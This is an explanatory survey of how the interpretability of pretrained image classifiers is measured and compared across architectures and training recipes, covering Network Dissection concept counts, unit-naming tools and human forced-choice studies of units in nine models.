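# Comparing the interpretability of pretrained image classifiers across architectures and training recipes

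## Image classifiers, their families and the ways their interpretability is scored

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and scores it for each category on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights set during training. Nobody can tell by reading these weights why a picture got a particular label. Interpretability research tries to make the inner workings of such networks understandable to people. In comparative studies, researchers apply one measure of interpretability to many pretrained models (classifiers that others have already trained) and rank the results.

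Such a ranking would be useful in practice. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, point to medical diagnosis and autonomous driving, where people have to be able to check a decision. If two models are about equally accurate, a hospital might reasonably prefer the one that is easier to inspect. A ranking would also be useful for research. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, had to compare old and new models to find out whether a decade of growth in models and datasets had made networks easier to understand.

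### From pixels to class scores

A colour picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer takes weighted sums of these numbers and passes them through a simple non-linear function to produce new numbers, called activations. Each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it. In trained networks, early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and later layers to textures, object parts and whole objects.

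Wan and colleagues write a classifier's prediction as ŷ = g(f(x)). The backbone f turns the image x into a list of features, and the classification head g turns the features into one score per class. The head is often a single linear layer, so the score for "fire engine" is a weighted sum of the features. The prediction ŷ is the class with the highest score.

### Model families

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) slide small filters across the image. A filter is a grid of weights, say 3 by 3. At each position it computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it, and the results form a map of where some pattern occurs. Each map is called a channel, and a layer may have hundreds. Because the same weights apply everywhere, a cat that moves to the left in the picture produces much the same response, moved to the left. Each layer combines values only from neighbouring positions.

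CNNs differ in how they arrange their filters. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) presented networks of 16 to 19 layers that stack 3 by 3 filters, now known as VGG. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network built from Inception modules. An Inception module runs filters of several sizes side by side and merges their outputs, so one layer can pick up both small and large patterns (*A Non-Technical Survey on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, 2018). *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced ResNet, which added shortcut connections. A block of layers in ResNet outputs y = F(x) + x, so it only has to learn the change F(x) to make to its input.

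*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, making 196 patches for a standard image. The network turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and adds information about its position. It also adds a class token, which doesn't represent any patch. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of the contents of all the tokens, with weights that depend on the image. A small network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the classification head uses only the class token.

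In a vision transformer (ViT), a patch in one corner can use information from the opposite corner from the first layer, and the model has to learn almost all spatial relations from scratch, which takes data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on ImageNet, the standard set of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of comparable size. When trained on 14 to 300 million images, ViTs matched or beat ResNets.

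Windowed transformers restore some of the locality. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses patches of only 4 by 4 pixels and computes attention within windows of 7 by 7 patches. The windows shift by about half their width from one layer to the next, so information can cross their borders. Between stages, the network merges each 2 by 2 group of patches into one, so the grid gets coarser with depth, much as in a CNN.

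Hybrids use both convolutional and transformer layers. *MobileViT* (Mehta and Rastegari, 2021) is a small hybrid network for phones. Its main block first applies convolutions to gather local information, then uses a transformer to relate distant positions. The block then puts the results back on the image grid and applies another convolution to fuse them with its input.

The families overlap. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started from a ResNet-50 and changed its design step by step to resemble Swin. They cut the image into patches at the input, widened the filters to 7 by 7 and dropped most of the non-linear functions. ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.8% to 81.4% during these changes, already above the Swin model with similar compute. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, is a CNN with no attention, but its layout is close to a transformer's.

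### Training recipes

That experiment started at 78.8%, up from the original ResNet-50's 76.1%. Liu and Mao's team made this gain before changing the architecture, by training for 300 passes over the data instead of 90, with a newer optimiser and heavier augmentation (random alterations of the training images). If a comparison between an old CNN and a new transformer ignores the training recipe, it can therefore attribute to the architecture a difference that came from training. This is true of accuracy, and there is no reason to think the same is not true of interpretability.

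Recipes differ most in the objective:

- **Supervised training** uses images with human labels, and adjusts the weights until the right class gets the highest score.
- **Self-supervised training** uses images alone. In MAE the network fills in hidden patches. In DINO and its successors DINOv2 and DINOv3 it learns to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. Such a model has no class scores until someone adds a head.
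- **Image-text training**, as in CLIP and SigLIP, uses pictures with their captions. One network encodes the image and another the text, and training pulls matching pairs together. To classify, the user compares the image with sentences such as "a photo of a cat".
- **Adversarially robust training** is a variant of supervised training. It includes images with tiny changes computed to fool the network, which then learns to resist them.

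Large self-supervised and image-text models are often called foundation models because many applications build on them. The training sets listed in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) range from 1.28 million to 3.6 billion images.

One architecture can be trained with several recipes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) includes ViT-B/16 models (mid-sized ViTs with 16-pixel patches) trained on ImageNet labels, with DINO on ImageNet, and with CLIP. Although the architecture is the same, the CLIP version differs from the other two in both training data and objective. Goldblum, Souri and colleagues had the same problem in *Battle of the Backbones* when they compared the accuracy of public models across many tasks. Supervised models did best overall, but largely because they had often been trained on larger datasets. When dataset sizes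 were equal, self-supervised models did better.

### Public model libraries

Researchers can survey hundreds of models because others have already trained them. The most used source is timm (PyTorch Image Models), a free library by Ross Wightman. Its November 2026 page, Wightman's *PyTorch Image Models* (2026), lists well over a hundred architectures, from VGG to DINOv3, nearly all with pretrained weights. All the models have the same basic interface, and since October 2026 they can all return the activations of their intermediate layers through a common command. A researcher can therefore write a measurement once and run it on every model.

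*Pandora's Regret* (2026), a study of evaluation metrics, needed only about a day on a single graphics processor to filter roughly 600 timm models, extract their features and fit a simple classifier to each.

The timm library does not provide a controlled experiment. According to Hugging Face's *Model Summaries*, some weights come from the original developers, some were converted from other software, and some were trained with timm's own script. *Geometric Stability* (2026) sorted 170 timm models into 36 families, using the training objective when it conflicted with the architecture, so a ViT trained with CLIP counted as "CLIP" rather than "ViT". Grouping by architecture instead would change the average for "transformers".

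### Units, features and attribution maps

A **unit** is a single neuron or, in a CNN, a single channel, usually averaged over image positions to give one number per picture. A channel whose value is high for pictures with dog snouts and low for other pictures is easy for people to describe. In a ViT, the nearest equivalent is one entry in the vectors that a layer computes for the patches. Zimmermann and colleagues took ViT units only from the small networks that process each token separately, but took CNN units from several kinds of layer, so "unit" means something slightly different in each family.

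A **polysemantic unit** responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. One proposed cause is **superposition**, in which the network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction, that is, a pattern across several units. Suppose a layer has two units and needs to represent three features. It could represent "dog" as (1, 0), "wheel" as (0, 1) and "grass" as (0.7, 0.7). The first unit then responds to dogs and grass, and the second to wheels and grass. This works tolerably well as long as the three seldom occur together. Zimmermann and colleagues mention as a reason for hope that larger models have more units to spare and might need less superposition.

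A **sparse autoencoder** is a second, separately trained network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary, with coefficients z that are mostly zero. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|,

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets the penalty for using many or large coefficients. Take the activations (0.7, 0.7) from the example. The autoencoder could write them as 0.7 of "dog" plus 0.7 of "wheel", at a penalty of 1.4λ, or as 1 of "grass", at a penalty of λ. It prefers the second. Each dictionary direction is a sparse feature, and researchers can test it for interpretability just as they test a unit.

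An **attribution map** is a heatmap for a single prediction that assigns each part of the image a share of the score for a class. For a photograph of a sled dog, the map might be bright over the dog's head or over the snow. The simplest method, saliency, measures how strongly the class score would change with a tiny change in each pixel. Other methods cover up parts of the image and measure how the score changes. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen attribution methods in *Does Explainability Transfer?*. Two of them trace the attention that flows to the class token, so they cannot run on a CNN.

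### Chance level and rank correlation

The chance level of a test is the score that random guessing would earn. In a forced-choice task, a person sees example images for a unit and picks which of two new images activates it more, so the chance level is 50%. A score of 80% is then three fifths of the way from chance to a perfect score. Other tests have different chance levels. If a test counts a heatmap as correct whenever its brightest point falls inside a box around the object, and the box fills 60% of the image, a random heatmap scores 60% on average.

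Rank correlation measures how far two rankings of the same models agree. The usual version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Suppose that one measure ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 0.8. In this calculation only the order counts. Five models that score between 79% and 81% produce a ranking just as five between 50% and 95% do, although noise alone could reshuffle the first group.

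### What a score may test

The surveys measure at least three different things under the name of interpretability.

Some methods test whether a person can tell what a unit responds to. The forced-choice task does this directly, and the Machine Interpretability Score automates the task by replacing the person with an image-similarity model.

Other scores measure whether an attribution map matches the model's behaviour. The researcher removes parts of the image and checks whether the class score falls most when the removed parts are those the map shows as brightest. The in-domain single-deletion score, for example, removes one patch at a time.

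A third group tests whether signals inside the model line up with the object in the picture. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, apply a transformer's final classification step to every patch, a technique called patch decoding. They compare the true class's average score on the object's patches with its average on the background patches. They call an image aligned if the object scores higher and inverted if the background does.

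A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. If the classifier in the sled dog example recognises the dog mainly by the snow, it may have a unit that responds only to snow, which anyone could identify from examples. A correct attribution map would highlight the snow, and so would fail a test of whether it marks the dog. A map that covered the dog would pass that test but misrepresent the model. Nishankar and colleagues therefore score faithfulness to the model and localisation of the object separately.

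Another difficulty with patch decoding is that most ViT classifiers are trained with the head applied only to the class token, as Schaffer and colleagues point out. Applying the head to a patch on a dog therefore won't necessarily produce "dog". Schaffer and colleagues found inverted patterns even in some accurate classifiers.

One attribution method can also produce maps that are easier to understand but less faithful than another's. Wan and colleagues ran twelve heatmap methods on a dataset of bird photographs. They used the share of the image that a heatmap covers as a rough proxy for how easy it is to read, and measured faithfulness by the loss of confidence after deleting the highlighted pixels. FinerCAM gave the most compact maps, covering about 10% of the image against 23% for the older Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM did slightly better on deletion (0.177 against 0.166). The gap is small,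 and compactness is a crude measure of human understanding. Still, the result illustrates a difficulty in ranking models by their attribution maps. The score depends on both the model and the method that produced the map, so a poor score may be due to either.

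## Counting units that match labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) made the first comparison of interpretability across architectures and training regimes in *Network Dissection*. They checked each unit of a CNN against a large set of labelled images. If a unit was active on roughly the same pixels that people had labelled "dog", they called it a dog detector. A network's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

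### From labelled pixels to a count

The labels come from Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which Bau and colleagues assembled from five earlier datasets. It has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark exact pixels, though texture and scene labels apply to a whole image. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "black", "leg" and "cat".

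The procedure for one layer is as follows.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record each unit's activation at each position.
2. For each unit, find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask, M.
4. Compare M with the labelled pixels L of every concept, and compute the overlap.
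5. If the best overlap exceeds 0.04, call the unit a detector for that concept.
6. Count the distinct concepts that have at least one detector in the layer.

The overlap in step 4 is the intersection over union (IoU),

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|,

where the sums run over all images that have labels of the relevant type.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 100,000 pixels, the "dog" labels cover 150,000, and 30,000 pixels are in both. The union is 100,000 + 150,000 − 30,000 = 220,000 pixels, so the IoU is about 0.14. If only 10,000 pixels were in both, the IoU would be 10,000 / 240,000, or 0.042. The unit would still count as a dog detector, although nine tenths of its mask lies outside dogs. That overlap is still greater than chance would produce. If dogs filled 1% of all pixels, a randomly placed mask would share about 1,000 pixels with them, giving an IoU of about 0.004.

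### Which networks matched the most concepts

Bau and colleagues applied the count to the last convolutional layer of four CNNs: VGG-16, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and AlexNet, a network from 2012 with five convolutional layers. They used versions trained on ImageNet and versions trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs with labels such as "kitchen" and "coast". ResNet matched the most concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on Places gave higher counts than training on ImageNet, perhaps because detecting the many objects in a scene helps to classify it.

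The order is less consistent in Bau (2017), the conference version of the paper, where the chart of all the models shows GoogLeNet ahead of VGG among the networks trained on ImageNet.

The slides *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, give exact figures for object concepts in two of the networks. The last column is the number of distinct objects divided by the size of the layer.

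| Network and training set | Units in layer | Units matching an object | Distinct objects | Distinct objects per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places | 256 | 81 | 40 | 15.6 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-152, Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 | 3.7 |

When trained on Places, ResNet matches about twice as many objects as AlexNet but has eight times as many units, so AlexNet matches almost four times as many objects per unit. The share of units that match any object is similar, at 38% for ResNet and 32% for AlexNet. Which network is more interpretable therefore depends on whether one wants a wide range of recognisable concepts or a layer in which most units are recognisable.

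Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) had the same problem in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study. They added DenseNet, another deep CNN, which came second to ResNet on the plain count. VGG came first when they divided the count by the number of units. They kept the plain count as their main measure because it reflects the diversity of concepts.

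### Training objective and training conditions

Bau and colleagues' comparison of training objectives was better controlled, since nearly all the networks used AlexNet or a close variant. The self-supervised tasks included putting shuffled image pieces in order, colouring grey photographs and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. According to the *Network Dissection* project page, none of these networks came near the counts for networks trained on ImageNet or Places labels. They had many texture detectors and few object detectors. The network that learned to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent whatever the training task requires.

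These self-supervised tasks are much older than DINOv2 or MAE, so the result is weak evidence about current self-supervised models. Language supervision looked more promising even then. When Zhou and colleagues trained a small ResNet to caption images, many object detectors emerged among its units.

Bau's team retrained AlexNet on Places, changing one training condition at a time. Three repeats from different random starting weights gave similar counts, so the starting weights probably don't explain the larger differences between networks.

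Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread during training. It raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but lowered the concept count considerably. Architectures that use batch normalisation don't always have low counts, since ResNet uses it and had the highest count.

The number of distinct concepts rose substantially when the researchers widened the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and replaced the fully connected layers above it with averaging. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few concepts. Because the experiment changed two things at once, the extra units may not explain the whole increase.

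Training length mattered mostly at the start. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 of the 300,000 batches in a normal run, with 256 images per batch. Some units switched concepts during training. Zhou and colleagues describe two that first matched roads and later matched cars and airplanes.

### Rotating the units

Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that random combinations of units were as meaningful as single units. If that were right, there would be no reason to inspect single units rather than any other direction in the layer. Bau and colleagues tested this claim by rotating the layer's representation.

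"Network Dissection" multiplied the 256 activations f(x) in AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix Q, which made each new unit a mixture of all the old ones. For example, suppose there are only two units, a dog detector with activation a and a wheel detector with activation b. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. The first new unit responds to both dogs and wheels, and neither new unit matches a single concept well.

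The rotation loses no information. If g is the rest of the original network, a new network g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) reverses the rotation and then applies g, so its predictions are identical to the original network's.

The full rotation removed 80% of the distinct concepts. Partial rotations removed fewer, and the loss grew with the angle. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places and on ImageNet, and the number of distinct concepts fell in both. They also tested whether a network could learn from rotated activations. After they retrained the upper layers, accuracy was 51.7% with rotation and 51.9% without.

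At least in AlexNet, training therefore tends to align single units, in particular, with concepts people have words for. The experiment also shows that accuracy is not a measure of interpretability, since two networks with identical predictions can have very different numbers of units that match labelled concepts.

A low count is ambiguous when ranking networks, because it may mean that a network lacks a concept or that it spreads the concept over several units. The rotated AlexNet, for example, represents dogs and wheels as well as the original does, but along directions that run across many units. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lowers the count by spreading concepts over more units, because networks trained with it can rotate their activations more easily during training. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem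 by testing sparse features instead of units.

### What a match leaves open

The count includes only concepts that Broden labels. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a clear meaning scores badly if its concept is missing from Broden. The method labelled one AlexNet unit "chequered", but people labelled it "windows".

Missing labels may also bias the comparison between training sets. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that Broden lacks many of the animal species that late units in ImageNet networks respond to, and that it suits networks trained on Places better. Some of the advantage of Places over ImageNet could therefore come from which concepts Broden labels.

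The counts also depend on the cut-offs. Bau and colleagues say that changing the 0.04 limit alters the number of detectors but leaves the order of the networks stable. The activation threshold biases the method against common concepts, because a unit's mask covers only 0.5% of all pixels. If a colour covers more than 12.5% of them, even a unit that fires only on that colour has an IoU below 0.005/0.125 = 0.04 and can't count as a detector. A later version of the method, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), raised the share to 1% and replaced the hand-drawn labels with the output of a segmentation model that covers 1,825 concepts. By this version's count, the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places had detectors for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

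*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) questions whether a match with a label makes a unit understandable. Even the best example units in the original study have an IoU of only about 0.3, and the 0.04 threshold is given without justification. As many as 37 units in ResNet match "airplane", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of one unit per concept. Colin and colleagues object that the method treats agreement with a label as interpretability.

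In one of the original examples, a GoogLeNet unit counts as an airplane detector with an IoU of 0.144, but it also responds to white ellipsoids. The label is correct but incomplete, and would mislead anyone who relied on it.

Human ratings partly support the automatic labels. Bau and colleagues showed online raters 15 image patches that strongly activated a unit and asked whether a label described most of them. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. But this check included only units that people had already found interpretable (194 of 256 in the last layer), so it doesn't measure how often the method labels a unit that nobody can understand.

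The 2023 critique also argues that a unit represents a concept only if the network uses it that way. It cites removal experiments from *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), in which accuracy on a class fell by only about 8% on average. Bau, Zhu and colleagues got larger effects by removing units in groups. They tested how well VGG-16 could tell ski resorts from other scenes, where chance accuracy is 50%. Removing the four most important units, which matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scene classes hardly changed. Units important to many classes also tended to have higher IoU scores.

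This is good evidence that the network uses some of its concept detectors. But the researchers chose the units by their importance to the class, not by their labels, so the result doesn't imply that removing all 37 airplane units would stop ResNet from recognising airplanes.

### Naming units without a fixed list

Several later tools don't use Broden's labels. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), by Oikarinen and Weng, uses CLIP to score how well each word in a list fits each image. It then labels a unit with the word that fits its most activating images well and other images less well. Users can change the list by editing a text file. MILAN uses a small network trained to describe a unit's most activating images, while Describe-and-Dissect uses existing language models. MAIA is a language-model agent that can also create or edit images to test its hypotheses. Linear Explanations describes a unit as a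 weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) stays closer to Network Dissection. The user supplies any list of concepts, and a segmentation model marks where each one appears. The method then searches for the logical combination of concepts, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", that best overlaps with the region where the unit is active. For 512 units of a ResNet-18, automatic masks did about as well as human ones, with an average IoU for the strongest activations of 0.079 compared with 0.070.

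So a fixed vocabulary is no longer necessary, but the names may not be reliable. Most human tests have shown raters only the images that activate a unit most. Raters could accept the name "dog" for a unit that responds only to huskies, because the name fits all its top images, even though most pictures of dogs leave the unit inactive. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng raised this objection in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025).

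In their crowd study, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how well a unit's activation correlated with whether the named thing was present across the ImageNet validation images. A perfect name would score 1. They tested five naming tools on 100 random units from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from ViT-B/16. Linear Explanations, restricted to one concept per unit, did best with an average of 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect with 0.16. The two tools built on large language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better than the simpler ones. Both scored about 0.12, as did INVERT, which relies on class labels.

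These figures are somewhat too low, because the raters were wrong about 13% of the time. The winner may also have had an advantage, because it chose its names with SigLIP, which the researchers also used to correct the human ratings. It still came first on both networks without that correction.

A low correlation could mean that the tool chose a bad name or that no short name fits the unit. Both seem to happen. In an automated test on ResNet-50, a version of Linear Explanations scored 0.18 with one concept per unit and 0.29 with about four on average, as one would expect if many units are polysemantic.

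Unit names can also change with the images used to find them. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, resampled the test images 100 times and named ResNet-50 units again each time. Network Dissection gave more stable and more concrete names than CLIP-Dissect, which sometimes produced words like "fostering" and "bibliographic".

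They also derive how far a measured IoU may be from its true value. With probability 1 − δ, the error for a given concept is at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of images in which the unit is active or the concept is present. For n = 1,000 and 95% confidence this comes to 0.043, slightly more than Network Dissection's whole cut-off of 0.04. The formula gives a worst case, and it treats each image as a single yes-or-no observation where Network Dissection counts pixels. It still suggests caution about units that barely pass, especially for rare concepts. Broden has only 38 images for the average scene label.

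### Concept counts in transformers

Network Dissection requires a map of each unit's activations over the image. In the last layer of a standard ViT, only the class token affects the prediction, and each of its units has one value per image. To run the method on ViT-B/16, Oikarinen and colleagues copied that value to every position, which they note is not how the method was meant to work. The resulting unit names had an average correlation of 0.03 in the automated test, compared with 0.12 for ResNet-50.

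CLIP-Dissect needs only one number per image from each unit, so it runs on either family. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used it to extend concept counts to four ViTs with the same architecture but different training recipes: supervised, DINOv2, CLIP and MAE. They named the 768 output units of each of the 12 blocks using a list of 20,000 common English words. Early layers had fewer than 100 distinct concepts, many of them colours. In the supervised model's first layer, 19 units were labelled "green". Late layers had about twice as many concepts, mostly objects, animals and plants. The supervised ViT tended to have the most distinct concepts and MAE the fewest.

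In both a ResNet-50 and the ViTs, units matched colours in the early layers, then textures, then objects in the later layers, even though nothing in a ViT's design forces its early layers to detect simple features. In the middle layers, the ResNet-50 had more texture units and the ViTs had more object units.

The counts are a poor basis for ranking these models because Dorszewski and colleagues kept the units whose similarity to their label was above the average for that layer. This leaves about 310 to 330 units in every ViT layer, however well the labels fit. The average similarity was about 0.17 for three of the ViTs and 0.21 for DINOv2, whose labels fit better. The researchers report that with one fixed cut-off for all models, DINOv2 would have stood out with more concepts.

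## Human tests of individual units in nine models

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the forced-choice task to measure how well example images help people predict a unit's activation. The task needs no list of labelled concepts, because people who understand what the unit responds to should choose correctly even if they have no word for it.

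### The forced-choice task

Each trial is about one unit, here a CNN channel. The participant sees nine example images that activate the unit most on one side of the screen and nine that activate it least on the other. Two test images, one from each end of the activation range, appear between them. The participant picks the test image they think belongs with the strongly activating examples and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. A unit's score is the share of correct answers.

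Suppose the strongly activating examples are close-ups of dogs and the weakly activating ones are cornfields. If the test images show a terrier and a cornfield, the answer is obvious. It is much less obvious if the strongly activating examples show dogs, car wheels and knitted scarves, as they might for a polysemantic unit.

Borowski and colleagues compared real example images, taken from ImageNet, with synthetic ones made by feature visualisation, a method that starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases a unit's activation. Many researchers expected synthetic images to be more informative because they should contain only what activates the unit, whereas photographs mix features. If a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that activate it most will show birds, and a person can't tell whether the feathers, the beaks or the blue sky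 matter.

People did better with photographs than with synthetic images in both experiments. In the first, ten people judged 45 channels of GoogLeNet. They scored 92% with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, and their correct answers took 3.7 seconds less on average with photographs. Without examples, they scored close to chance. The second experiment tested 23 people on 80 channels and varied the number of examples. With a single strongly activating example, people scored 73% if it was a photograph and 64% if it was synthetic. With all 18 examples, they scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. People who had worked with CNNs did no better than people who hadn't, which suggested that later studies could recruit participants online.

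After the first experiment, a few participants said that the weakly activating examples had been a crucial clue. If they could tell which test image belonged with those examples, they chose the other one. Participants could therefore answer correctly without knowing what activates the unit.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, found another way people can beat 50% without understanding a unit. They showed online participants two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. People scored 60% with no examples and about 67% with either real or synthetic ones. Without examples, they could still guess that covering the main object would matter more than covering a patch of sky. So 10 of the roughly 17 points above chance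 didn't depend on the examples.

### Nine models and four comparisons

Borowski and colleagues had studied a single network, and they warned that their results did not show how useful the examples would be for comparing CNNs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel took up that comparison in their 2023 study. They chose nine models that differ along four axes:

- Size: the models range from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million.
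- Design: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 are CNNs of different widths and depths. ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B use different kinds of layers.
- Training data: the study includes ResNet-50 and ViT-B in two versions each, one trained on ImageNet and one trained with CLIP on 400 million samples from LAION, a public collection of images with captions.
- Robustness: a standard ResNet-50 is compared with one that had adversarially robust training.

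The robustness comparison has the fewest confounds, since CLIP changes both the training objective and the data. GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B differ in almost everything, so a difference in their interpretability would be weak evidence for an effect of size.

Zimmermann and colleagues chose each unit by first picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. Late layers of a CNN usually have the most units, so drawing from the whole network would have produced mostly units from those layers. A model's score is therefore closer to an average over layers than to an average over all its units.

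The researchers skipped the first convolutional layer, whose filters people can inspect directly. In most of the CNNs, they drew units from convolutions, normalisation layers and the outputs of blocks with shortcut connections. In GoogLeNet, they drew units only from the last layers of each Inception module, to match earlier work. GoogLeNet's score therefore covers a narrower range of units than the other CNNs' scores, and this choice could explain some of its good performance.

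The researchers chose the number of units using a pilot study and a power analysis, a calculation of the sample needed to detect a difference of a given size. In the pilot, GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50 differed by 10 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 15 points. The researchers decided that a 10-point difference between models would matter in practice, and calculated that they needed 86 units per model to detect it. They settled on 84 because 84 units with 30 answers each make 2,520 trials, which divide evenly into 40 trials for each of 63 people.

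The participants were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each did at least five practice trials, then 40 real trials mixed with five that had obvious answers. Nobody saw the same unit twice. The 30 answers for each unit cover ten different pairs of test images, with three answers per pair.

The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who missed more than one of the obvious trials, finished in under 135 seconds, or chose the same screen position in over 90% of trials. Of 133,310 answers from more than 1,900 people, 76,000 passed the quality checks. Another 10,570 answers failed only because the person had taken part before.

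Zimmermann and colleagues released the answers as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI), with the images, confidence ratings and reaction times. The dataset covers 767 units and includes the answers that failed the checks, stored separately from the main data. The experiments cost about $12,000. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000, so the researchers hoped others would use IMI to develop an automatic substitute for human judges.

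### Scores near 80% for every model

All nine models scored around 80% when the examples were photographs. Their ImageNet accuracy varied far more, from about 60% to 85%, and did not predict how well people understood their units. A measure of how closely a model's classifications resemble human ones did not predict this either.

Most of the 36 pairwise differences between the nine models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model, did better than ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B. The significance tests support the conclusion that neither larger models nor larger datasets brought a visible gain over GoogLeNet. On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues describe GoogLeNet as more interpretable than all eight newer models, which is a stronger claim than the tests support. The study had enough units to detect differences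 of 10 points reliably, but could easily have missed differences of two or three.

Synthetic examples were less helpful than photographs for every model the researchers tested with both. They didn't test the two ViTs with synthetic images because they found no sound way to generate such images for these models. Even for CNNs, a fair comparison is hard because earlier researchers had mostly tuned feature visualisation on GoogLeNet, and settings that work well there can fail elsewhere, sometimes even for another unit in the same layer.

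Zimmermann and colleagues therefore adjusted two settings for each unit. They ran the optimisation until it stopped making progress, and they set the pressure for variety among the nine synthetic images as high as they could while each image still activated the unit at least as much as the best photograph. They left the other settings unchanged, so GoogLeNet may still have had some advantage.

Training affected scores most clearly when the tests used synthetic images. With these images, the robust ResNet-50 scored substantially higher than the standard ResNet-50, and significantly higher than every other model except GoogLeNet. A plausible reason is that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to noise-like patterns. In an ordinary network, changing pixels to increase a unit's activation often produces such patterns, which mean nothing to a person. In a robust network, the optimisation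 has to produce something more recognisable.

But even for the robust model, photographs helped people far more than synthetic images did. Its units had no comparable advantage when people saw photographs, so its gain may show only that feature visualisation works better on robust networks. A model's score in this test therefore depends on how the examples were made as well as on the model. In some models, but not in general, the units that people understood well from photographs also tended to be the ones they understood well from synthetic images.

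For almost all models, participants shown example photographs were right more often when they felt sure, but with synthetic images this was true for at most two models.

### Less extreme test images

The standard task uses only the most extreme images, so a score of 80% may overstate how well people understand these units. For each unit, the researchers ranked the images in the ImageNet training set by activation. They took the strongly activating examples from the top 180 and the strongly activating test images from the next 20. These 200 images make up less than 0.02% of the training set.

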